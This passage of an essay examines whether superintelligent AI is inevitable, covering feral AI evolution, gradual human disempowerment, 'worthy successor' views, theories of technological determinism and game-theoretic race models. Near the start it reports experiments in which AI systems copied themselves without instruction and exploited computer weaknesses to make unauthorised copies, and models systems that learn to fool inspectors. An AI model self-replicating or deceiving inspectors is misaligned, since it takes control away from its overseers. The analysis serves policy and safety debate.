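Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that farmers select animals for traits such as milk and fur, which barely affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which has a large effect on how easy it is to control. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. That is true, but chess programs can only play chess, and companies are selling agents that browse the web, write software and spend money.

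The two sides disagree most about how near feral AI is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that none of this was evolution, but feral evolution would need this ability to self-copy. Once such systems were loose, an imperfect attempt to remove them would leave behind the ones best at hiding, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects the result to look like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has been expensive but never catastrophic.

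The law's effect depends heavily on detection. In the earlier example, suppose that one heedless system in ten, or 1% of all systems, can fool the inspectors. These systems keep growing by half each round, while the law shrinks the other heedless systems as before. After twelve rounds, the systems that fool the inspectors are a majority. The law has delayed a heedless majority, but it has also produced a market where most AIs are good at deceiving inspectors.

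Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want control before release. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised their paper, reports that they want control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". That is a lot to ask when anyone can already download capable models and alter them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer something that a regulator could start on. They would check an AI system for five features:

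- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways of varying them, such as rewriting its own instructions.
- Something, such as profit or user engagement, decides which versions last.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each version's ancestry, make every version revocable, and test in advance that they can shut it down. No agent could acquire computing power or deploy itself without supervision. Most of these measures steer AI, while the last is a narrow ban. They would be useful even if Boudry is right about the timing, because they help check that AI is still domesticated.

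### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control to AIs that stay perfectly obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well. The first is that people can influence them by voting, shopping, striking and protesting. The second is that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but it protects people even when nobody is trying to protect them.

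AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people one job at a time. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to those that let AI decide faster. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as governments funded by oil already do, and AI police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People's loss of influence in one area would spread to others, because companies with more economic power can buy political influence and use it to gain still more economic power.

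At first people might be richer than ever but have less say. Later, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Competition selects for the companies and governments that rely least on people, so this could happen without a selfish AI or a plot, even if every AI obeyed its owner.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a problem for Moravec's plan, in which human voters tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds. They argue that such redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

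This doesn't have to end badly. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, and retired people have considerable political influence although most no longer work. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and pensioners share a country with workers who expect to grow old. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the need for people's labour if the institutions are in place first. They are weaker evidence of what happens when hardly anyone's labour is needed.

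Kulveit and colleagues propose several kinds of policy. Governments could measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. They could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important work. They could also strengthen human influence with faster democratic procedures, laws that people can still understand, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and AIs serving people.

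They acknowledge that restrictions on AI give up some of its economic benefits, and that the more they give up, the harder companies will work to get around them. A country that acts alone may also fall behind countries whose people have already lost their influence. They expect these restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Their position is weaker than that of Hendrycks, who at least knows which behaviour he wants to make unprofitable. But several of their stopgaps, such as the measurements, would cost little and show whether the process they fear is under way.

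### What would make a successor worthy

Hendrycks and Kulveit want people to stay in charge. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes a "worthy successor" will eventually take over, but he too worries about what an ungoverned process would produce. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests "how we should define and create" such a successor, and his January 2026 interview with NonZero Newsletter (2026) covered kinds of succession to avoid.

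In his essays, Faggella describes a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He looks for two traits in particular. One is consciousness, since an AI that felt nothing could not enjoy the future it inherited. The other is autopoiesis, a term from biology for self-making, which he uses for the ability to keep growing and discover new kinds of experience and value. Neither trait requires treating people well, so an AI could have both and still be a disaster for humanity.

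In his essays on international governance, Faggella argues, roughly, that the major powers should agree on what kinds of AI anyone may build and be open enough about their research to check on one another, because otherwise they are likely to end up fighting. He does not conclude that companies should race to build a successor to humanity. He also predicts a "political singularity", which London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him, explains as the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions.

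If a successor has to be worthy, somebody must be able to tell whether it is and stop it if it is not. The selection argument makes this urgent because market competition does not reward an AI for being conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has removed all consciousness from it. He called it a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that Kulveit and colleagues quote. For Faggella this would be about the worst possible outcome, and an unregulated race could produce it without anyone noticing.

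Testing would be hard. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Self-directed growth is easier to observe, but an AI that is better at it may also be harder to stop if it fails the rest of the test. Testing therefore has to begin on weaker systems, which may change as they grow.

Behavioural tests also miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues warn. An AI that fails catastrophically once in a million runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 test runs without failing.

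Whoever runs the tests also needs authority over every developer, since a company could otherwise build a candidate that had failed elsewhere. So a believer in worthy succession needs inspectors, shared standards and the power to reject a candidate, much as Hendrycks does. People also have to keep enough influence to use that power. If they lose that influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, they could already be unable to reject a successor by the time anyone builds one to judge.

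## The case that people choose how technology develops

Hendrycks, Kulveit and Faggella all assume that people can still decide which AIs to build. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case that people have no such power over any technology in *The Technological Society* (1964). He used the word "technique" for the search for the most efficient method in every activity, from factory work to propaganda. He believed these methods had grown into an artificial world with its own laws, and that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

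He reasoned that each technique makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Progress is therefore self-reinforcing. Once the necessary techniques exist, anyone with the right training can take the next step, so one scientist's refusal makes little difference.

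In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. These cases suggest that when many people look for the same thing, somebody usually finds it. They don't show that people have to look for it, or have to use it once they have it. The list also leaves out inventions that people could have made but didn't pursue.

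Ellul's theory is also a poor basis for saying that AI is inevitable. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) points out that Ellul accepted that people make real choices about particular technologies, and that any one technology can run into barriers. But he thought these choices made no difference to the whole "ensemble" of techniques. AI is broad but still one technology among many, so a society could give it up without contradicting Ellul's theory. He also made his forecast conditional, saying it would come true "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* finds a message of freedom and hope in his wider work.

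### Sleepwalking into technology

Winner, an American political theorist, agreed that technology often seems out of control, but he thought Ellul had confused inventing things with using them. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. These were the basic parts of a railway, but the ancient world used the engine only as a toy and the cart only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays.

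Winner argues that technology seems to run itself because people stop making decisions about it. He takes his best example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, a Sámi people in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and reindeer herders soon bought their own to replace skis and dogsleds. They could now round up the herds in a single fast drive, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The reindeer went half wild and had fewer calves, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. Within a few years, a fairly equal society had become clearly unequal.

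The Skolts chose to adopt the snowmobile, without anyone choosing the changes that followed. Winner thinks modern societies treat most technology this way, and he calls this "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". Democratic politics does little to prevent it, because people usually organise to defend an interest only when they know it is under threat. The families who later lost their herds had no reason to campaign against snowmobiles when the first one arrived.

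The word "somnambulism" seems too hopeful, because it suggests that people only need to wake up. A herder who foresaw everything might still have bought a snowmobile once the neighbours had them, to avoid falling behind. The herders would have needed both better foresight and a rule that applied to all of them to get a different result.

Winner also answered the successor claim, which was already familiar in 1977. He quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that "the Tool we have invented is our successor" and that people had nothing to regret. Winner replies that writers like Clarke describe history in terms that leave out human decisions, then announce that humans no longer have a part in it, so they assume what they claim to discover. Sutton's account of four stages, from dust to designed minds, has the same problem. A history told on that scale would leave out parliaments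 even if parliaments had decided everything in the last stage.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Winner argued mostly from political theory. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, wanted a method for studying how particular designs win. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist can't say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays are real, since that kind of explanation can't account for why some accepted N-rays, which don't exist. Applied to machines, the rule means researchers can't explain a design's success by saying it worked better. They have to find out who thought it worked better and at what tasks.

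Their main example from technology is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard model was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. A wheel 1.5 metres across carried him 4.7 metres. But the rider sat high up and almost directly over the front axle, so a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

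Pinch and Bijker begin by finding the groups of people who saw the high-wheeler differently. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a summary of the method, lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists" among them. Well-off young men rode for sport and liked the speed, and some also liked the danger. Many people thought it improper for a woman to ride a high-wheeler, and long skirts made it harder, so women mostly rode tricycles. Older men worried about falling. Anti-cyclists hated the machines, and some threw stones at riders. The same object was exciting to one group and dangerous to another, which Pinch and Bijker call "interpretative flexibility".

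Each group's problem led to different designs, several of which worked. Some makers kept a large front wheel but moved the rider back or replaced the pedals with levers. One American firm put the small wheel in front. Others used two low wheels and a chain. A chain that turned the back wheel twice for every turn of the pedals let a 75-centimetre wheel cover the same 4.7 metres, so riders no longer had to sit high to go fast.

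Bicycles with low wheels shook badly on rough roads, and John Dunlop designed his air-filled tyre of 1888 to reduce the shaking. Sporting cyclists did not think shaking was a problem, and many found the fat tyres ridiculous. They adopted the tyre for speed after riders using it began winning races, while other riders wanted it for comfort.

Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute closure. It can happen when a group finds that a design solves a different problem from the one its maker had in mind, as with the tyre. It can also happen when people are persuaded that a problem has gone away, for example by advertisements promising near-perfect safety. Either way, according to *The Social Construction of Technology*, a discussion of the method, designers stop when the relevant groups accept that the thing works for them. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, says the whole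 process took nineteen years. By the end, people took it for granted that a bicycle has low wheels, a diamond frame, a rear chain drive and air tyres. A racing cyclist of 1880 would have called the high-wheeler the best bicycle in the world, though it is easy now to see it as a silly early attempt.

The cycling historian Nick Clayton argued in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker's study relied on unreliable older histories and got some facts wrong. Physical constraints also mattered more than the study's emphasis on social groups suggests. Those groups decided that races were a good test of a tyre, but the result depended on how the tyres performed. People can choose only among designs that are physically possible, and for some problems there may be only one.

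### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

In about thirty years, American nuclear missiles went from missing their targets by a few kilometres to missing by about a hundred metres. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the engineers and officers involved for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He concluded that accuracy had improved because particular people wanted it and fought for it, even though the steady improvement looks like ordinary technical progress.

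His best evidence comes from comparing missiles and airliners. Both used inertial guidance, in which instruments measure every acceleration and calculate the vehicle's position from that. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required great accuracy, so it kept paying for improvements. The Navy's early submarine missiles only had to threaten cities, so accuracy mattered less to it until its goals changed. Airlines wanted cheap, reliable equipment, and its accuracy levelled off around 1970, once it was good enough to find an airport. The same technology developed differently for different customers, which would be strange if it had a natural path of its own.

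MacKenzie also explained that steady improvement can look like a law of nature because people expect it to continue, plan around it, and so keep it going. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry came to treat the forecast as a timetable, and from the 1990s it published roadmaps so that toolmakers would know what chip factories would need and when.

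A small example with invented numbers shows how a timetable can make itself true. A chipmaker, a toolmaker and a software company are each deciding whether to invest in the next generation of chips. Each gains 20 if all three invest, but a company that invests loses 10 if either of the others holds back. If a company thinks that each of the others will invest with probability p, independently, its expected gain is:

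20p² − 10(1 − p²) = 30p² − 10

At p = 50% this is −2.5, so no company invests. At 60% it is +0.8, so they all do. A forecast that makes the companies slightly more confident can therefore lead them to invest and produce the chips it predicted.

The forecast still has to be physically possible. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. The chips ran too hot, and Intel cancelled its planned design in 2004. Most processors today run at roughly half the speed Intel forecast, although the whole industry had expected more.

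The same example works in reverse for slowing a technology. A credible law that lowered each company's confidence from 60% to 50% would stop all three from investing, even if it banned nothing that year. This is true only when companies need one another. A company that could profit alone would still invest, and one that feared a rival might invest more if it became surer that the rival would invest.

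### Four kinds of determinism

By the 2000s most researchers in science and technology studies regarded determinism as a mistake, yet people outside the field went on using it. Sally Wyatt, in her 2008 essay *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, argued that her colleagues should study this instead of dismissing it. She distinguished four kinds:

- Descriptive determinism is the ordinary theory, meant as a true account of how technology develops. Verdon's "will of the universe" belongs here, and so does any version of Sutton's forecast that no decision could alter.
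- Methodological determinism is a way of doing research. The researcher starts with a technology and traces its effects, without claiming that it had to exist. Kulveit and colleagues do roughly this when they suppose that AI replaces human labour and ask what happens to democracy.
- Normative determinism is a complaint that technology has escaped political control, as in Winner's account of drift or the version that Dotson takes from Bimber.
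- Justificatory determinism is the use of "technology made us do it" to defend a decision, as when a manager blames computers for redundancies the company wanted anyway.

Claims that AI will succeed humanity contain all four, but people who build AI most often use them to justify their work. A company hiring engineers and buying chips to build superintelligence will say that it is coming whatever anyone does. The company usually adds that it can make superintelligence arrive sooner or under safer control, which concedes that people can still slow or steer it.

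Not every such statement is an excuse. The laboratory employee in Teslo's account thought superintelligence was unstoppable and wished it were not. A convenient belief can also be true, so pointing out who benefits from it does not refute it. Wyatt's categories help only by showing what kind of support a statement needs. A descriptive claim needs evidence about how technologies develop, while a company's justification also needs an argument that the company should be the one to build this technology now.

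### How AI came to look inevitable

The evidence for the descriptive claim about AI comes largely from upward trends. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this style of argument to the historian Henry Adams. Adams noticed how fast coal output was doubling, turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared that a runaway change he called the singularity was certain, although nobody could yet say how it would happen. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, gave the fullest version of the argument. He accepts that each technology's growth eventually levels off, but he thinks a new technology always takes over and grows faster, a pattern he extends back to the Big Bang.

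Later writers made more careful claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts. But Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. Experts who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to answer, so the results may partly reflect the old faith in acceleration.

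Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts about AI depend on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovation will outpace obstacles. They also criticise sceptics. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

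AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, and doubts about whether machines can do serious intellectual work now look weak. Borretti (2026) argues in *On Inevitability* that superintelligence is not inevitable, but admits that it is easy to believe otherwise when AI has gone in five years from barely stringing a sentence together to autonomous cybercrime. This rapid progress supports the forecast that AI will keep improving if people keep paying for it. It doesn't establish that the improvement is inevitable, because it happened while investors were spending heavily, and we can't tell from it what would have happened if governments had stopped them.

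Fisher and Severini warn that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. AI companies invest partly because they fear their rivals will be first, whereas the chip companies behind Moore's law invested because they trusted their partners to be ready. Fisher and Severini say they do not aim to discredit people who expect AI to transform society.

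James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, describes "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He points out that forecasters have long placed human-level AI between five and twenty years away, which is close enough to attract investment but far enough off to postpone awkward questions. Investors then put in money, researchers follow it, and other kinds of AI lose funding and researchers. He mentions existing alternatives, including data projects run by Indigenous communities and union agreements on how software may manage workers.

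The account of money and researchers is plausible, but O'Sullivan also treats the whole subject as a cover for profit, and his examples don't quite fit that view. He says governments delayed regulation to protect their national champions, but he also complains that an American executive order, a British taskforce and part of the European Union's AI Act focused too much on powerful future systems. In those three cases, the belief that superintelligence was coming seems to have encouraged governments to act, even if O'Sullivan thinks they addressed the wrong problem.

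Language can matter even where nobody forecasts anything. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word leads people to see themselves as slow calculators and to think less of their own agency. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that an AI is a "higher form of life" because it is "better at most tasks", a step the successor claim needs. The objection is weaker against people who use "superhuman" only to describe performance, because an AI that felt nothing could still outperform everyone at hacking. Vallor agrees that governing such systems is urgent.

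Critics of AI can also make it seem inevitable, according to *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, a paper by Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Inevitability is one of five "decoys" they describe, which are topics that draw attention away from who is gaining money and power. The claim is useful to companies because they can maintain it despite bad news. If human-level AI is late, they move the date, and if a town blocks a data centre, they treat the setback as a reason to invest more. Even consulting the public can help them, because a meeting about how to make a system less biased starts from the assumption that the system will be built. Vertesi and colleagues criticise the organisers of such meetings, who usually mean well, only for focusing on the wrong issue.

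This is a useful warning, but on this account any argument about what AI is, its safety, jobs or regulation helps the industry, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Vertesi and colleagues want critics to challenge the investments and alliances behind AI instead, which would presumably require laws too. A simpler test would be whether the people consulted can say no. A town that can reject a data centre, rather than only comment on the landscaping, is making a decision about AI.

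### Choosing a design and refusing a technology

Winner attacked studies like the one of the bicycle in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that they explained where designs came from but neglected what the designs did to people. He also objected that they concentrated on groups with enough influence to affect the outcome and rarely examined who had been left out or why. A similar study of the snowmobile might record that herders, dealers and the manufacturer were all satisfied with it. It could easily miss the families who lost their reindeer, because their trouble began after the design was settled.

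The claim that people choose how technology develops can obscure which people choose how AI develops. Showing that a few companies had a choice establishes that they are responsible for it, but doesn't give anyone else a say.

Choosing a technology's design is also different from refusing the technology. The bicycle could have had a different shape, and missiles could have stayed less accurate, but people still got both. The anti-cyclists, who wanted no bicycles at all, lost. These studies are therefore good evidence that people can steer technology, and MacKenzie's work on forecasts suggests that they can sometimes slow it, but the studies are weak evidence that anyone could have refused it altogether.

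In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner wrote that the decision to use a technology at all "far outweighs" decisions about how to use it. This seems too strong even for his own example, since the Skolts might have kept more of their equality if each village had owned its snowmobiles in common. But he was right that the two decisions are different, and he saw how hard it becomes to refuse a technology once it has taken up the available space and money.

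MacKenzie came closest to arguing that people can undo a whole technology. In a 1995 paper, he and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by working alongside experts and cannot fully write down. In their view, people could partly "uninvent" the bomb if countries stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, because the skill would fade as the designers retired and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

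AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it without knowing how its developers made it, and copying it costs almost nothing. The most advanced chips are more like nuclear weapons, because making them takes skills that only a few companies have. A government that wanted to prevent the next generation of AI would therefore have a better chance of stopping production of the chips than of recalling the software.

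## Whether competition makes AI unstoppable

A government that kept advanced chips away from its own AI developers would still have rivals abroad. This is the argument for inevitability that doesn't assume a cosmic purpose, and people who dread superintelligence can accept it as easily as people who welcome it. It also supports Sutton's first step, that nobody runs the world. Fisher and Severini find an early version in a 1993 paper for NASA, in which Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to have it first.

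Competition makes AI unstoppable only if it pushes countries to build and use AI, and if someone can build AI no matter what any one country does.

### The order of inventions

*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), argued that technology develops in a fixed order. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, nuclear power follows electricity, and no society can skip a stage. Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a shared frontier. Advances are mostly small steps, so nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Scientists can also roughly predict what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years, which would be impossible if inventions arrived at random.

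He also gave two reasons to expect technologies to develop in a certain order. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they can't build what their industries can't make. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get a piston that fitted its cylinder, because accurate metalworking was still new. AI fits this pattern well, since researchers had the basic idea of a neural network by the 1940s but had to wait for fast chips and the huge stock of text on the internet.

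A technology doesn't have to appear just because its prerequisites exist. Australia has had electricity for well over a century and has no nuclear power stations. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and he thought rewards and policy affected the direction technology took. For example, the French and the English both tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method didn't spread in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

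Heilbroner's essay is one of the best known in favour of determinism, but it ends close to a call for regulation. He concluded that determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which markets had released technical change while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until people built much stronger public control.

### How often people have the same idea

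Simultaneous discoveries are limited evidence that stopping one AI developer would be useless. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases and concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that no single inventor is necessary. But most of the cases come from science and mathematics, and some are hardly simultaneous, such as a result in geometry that Saccheri reached in 1733 and Lobachevsky in 1840.

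A list of coincidences also can't show how common coincidences are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects attempts to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In a shared database where biologists deposit nearly all the protein shapes they work out, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in the next twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

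Those figures are for ordinary discoveries, and promising ones attract more researchers. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years is only 12%. Everyone in the field knows that more capable AI would be important, so one laboratory dropping out will probably make little difference.

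But the 10% depends on how many people are looking and how much money they have. If an agreement between governments cut it to 1%, the chance that nobody made the discovery in twenty years would be 82%. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one laboratory can't prevent AI by declining to build it, but not that a refusal binding every laboratory would fail.

### Everything possible, eventually

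In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) made a bolder forecast, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". If they neglect one route, they may find another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. For example, a country that banned the training of large models but kept improving its chips and algorithms would make that training cheaper every year.

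The condition about efforts ceasing leaves a way to avoid the conjecture's conclusion, but it seems to require giving up on science in general. Bostrom also mentions a less drastic way for the conjecture to fail. It would be false if people could develop some important technology and never did, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent, well-enforced ban on superintelligence would be such an exception. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that the ban will fail.

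The conjecture also gives no dates. Bostrom says that priorities can bring some capabilities forward, that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that people may never use a capability they have. The point about order supports a policy he had proposed some years earlier, differential technological development, which appears in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*. The policy is to hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and to speed up beneficial ones. Bostrom proposes this even though he finds it plausible that nearly everything possible will eventually arrive.

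### Competition between societies

None of these arguments explains why a society would have to adopt a technology it could do without. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation he called military-economic adaptationism in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. When one society adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours have to copy it or risk losing land, trade and people. After enough rounds, the societies that remain are mostly those that adopted the technology, whether or not anyone liked the result. Hendrycks describes the same selection process among AIs.

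Dafoe put it more briefly in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Japan's history shows how a country can develop with and without competitive pressure. From the 1630s its rulers shut out most foreigners, and with no dangerous enemy nearby, they could let their weapons fall far behind Europe's for two centuries. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan then industrialised so fast that in 1905 its navy destroyed a Russian fleet.

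Dafoe doesn't think this mechanism works everywhere. He thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending above all on the scale they study. Someone who studies one design over a few years will find groups making choices, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle. Over centuries and across whole societies, competition removes many of the options. The mechanism also depends on rivals putting enough pressure on a society to punish it for abstaining from a technology, and on that technology giving a real advantage in war or trade.

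AI meets some of these conditions better than others. It could clearly give a large advantage to a country that controls it. But people who call AI unstoppable usually mean over the next ten or twenty years, while Dafoe's mechanism is most reliable over much longer periods. The penalty for falling behind is also smaller than it was. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, so a country that declines a technology today is more likely to lose income and influence than to disappear. And competition doesn't favour a technology that ruins whoever adopts it, which is what many people fear superintelligence would do.

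Dafoe himself is not a fatalist. He argued in the interview that people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will last.

### Why it gets harder to stop later

A country that wants to hold back faces pressure from the systems already in place as well as from its rivals. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and institutions build up around it. In his view, society can shape young systems fairly easily, but systems shape society more as they mature.

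One of Hughes's examples is the German chemical company BASF, which built enormous high-pressure plants before and during the First World War to make ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser and explosives. After the war it had too little work for its expert engineers and expensive equipment, so it turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with imports. In December 1933 IG Farben, the group BASF had joined, signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes thought the company's commitment to its technology helped draw it towards the regime.

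Momentum can be overcome, but usually only when several pressures act together. Hughes described how American carmakers moved to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970. They faced three pressures, any one of which might have failed alone: expensive petrol, the loss of customers to foreign compact cars, and new legal standards for pollution and fuel economy.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

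Collingridge wanted governments to keep technology controllable by favouring technologies that would be easy to correct and by not depending on any one of them too soon. A hospital that adopts AI but keeps enough staff who can work without it is following this advice. Competition makes the advice harder to follow, because a competing hospital may save money by letting those staff go.

### A game between two states

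A simple game with invented numbers shows how competition affects each side's choices. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people mean when they say that rivalry makes AI unstoppable.

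The 4 assumes that a state which races alone can control what it builds. Suppose it can't be sure of that, and the prize is worth only 2. If B holds, A now gets 3 by holding and 2 by racing, so mutual holding is stable and neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that holds while its rival races still gets 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and what A should do depends on how far it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold with probability q, its expected results are:

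hold: 3q

race: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding is better when q is above 50%.

The 2 could represent an even chance of winning 4 or getting nothing. If losing control counts as 0, racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of losing control passes 25%. If losing control counts as −6, the threshold is 10%. A state can therefore prefer a deal even if it thinks disaster is unlikely, as long as it thinks the disaster would be bad enough.

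But both states need to see the danger. If A thinks the lone racer's prize is 2 but B thinks it is 4, B will race whatever A does, and A will expect this and race as well. Research that shows how hard superintelligence is to control could therefore do as much for a treaty as diplomacy.

Verification can help even with the optimist. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret racer early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both end up with 1. With the prize back at 4, a state that cheats on a holding rival can expect:

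d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 whenever d is above one third, so inspectors could miss more than half of all cheats and cheating would still not be worthwhile. With the prize at 2, inspections also reduce how much each side needs to trust the other. Holding is then better when q is above (1 − d)/2. If the chance of detection is 60%, each state only needs to think its rival is more than 20% likely to hold.

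Real competition involves more than two players, which makes holding harder. If a single racer can spoil the result for everyone, each player needs all its rivals to hold. With nine rivals who each independently hold with a probability of 90%, the chance that all nine hold is only 39%, below the 50% that the assurance game requires without inspectors. Whether players hold therefore depends heavily on how many states and companies could build superintelligence.

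### The race in late 2026

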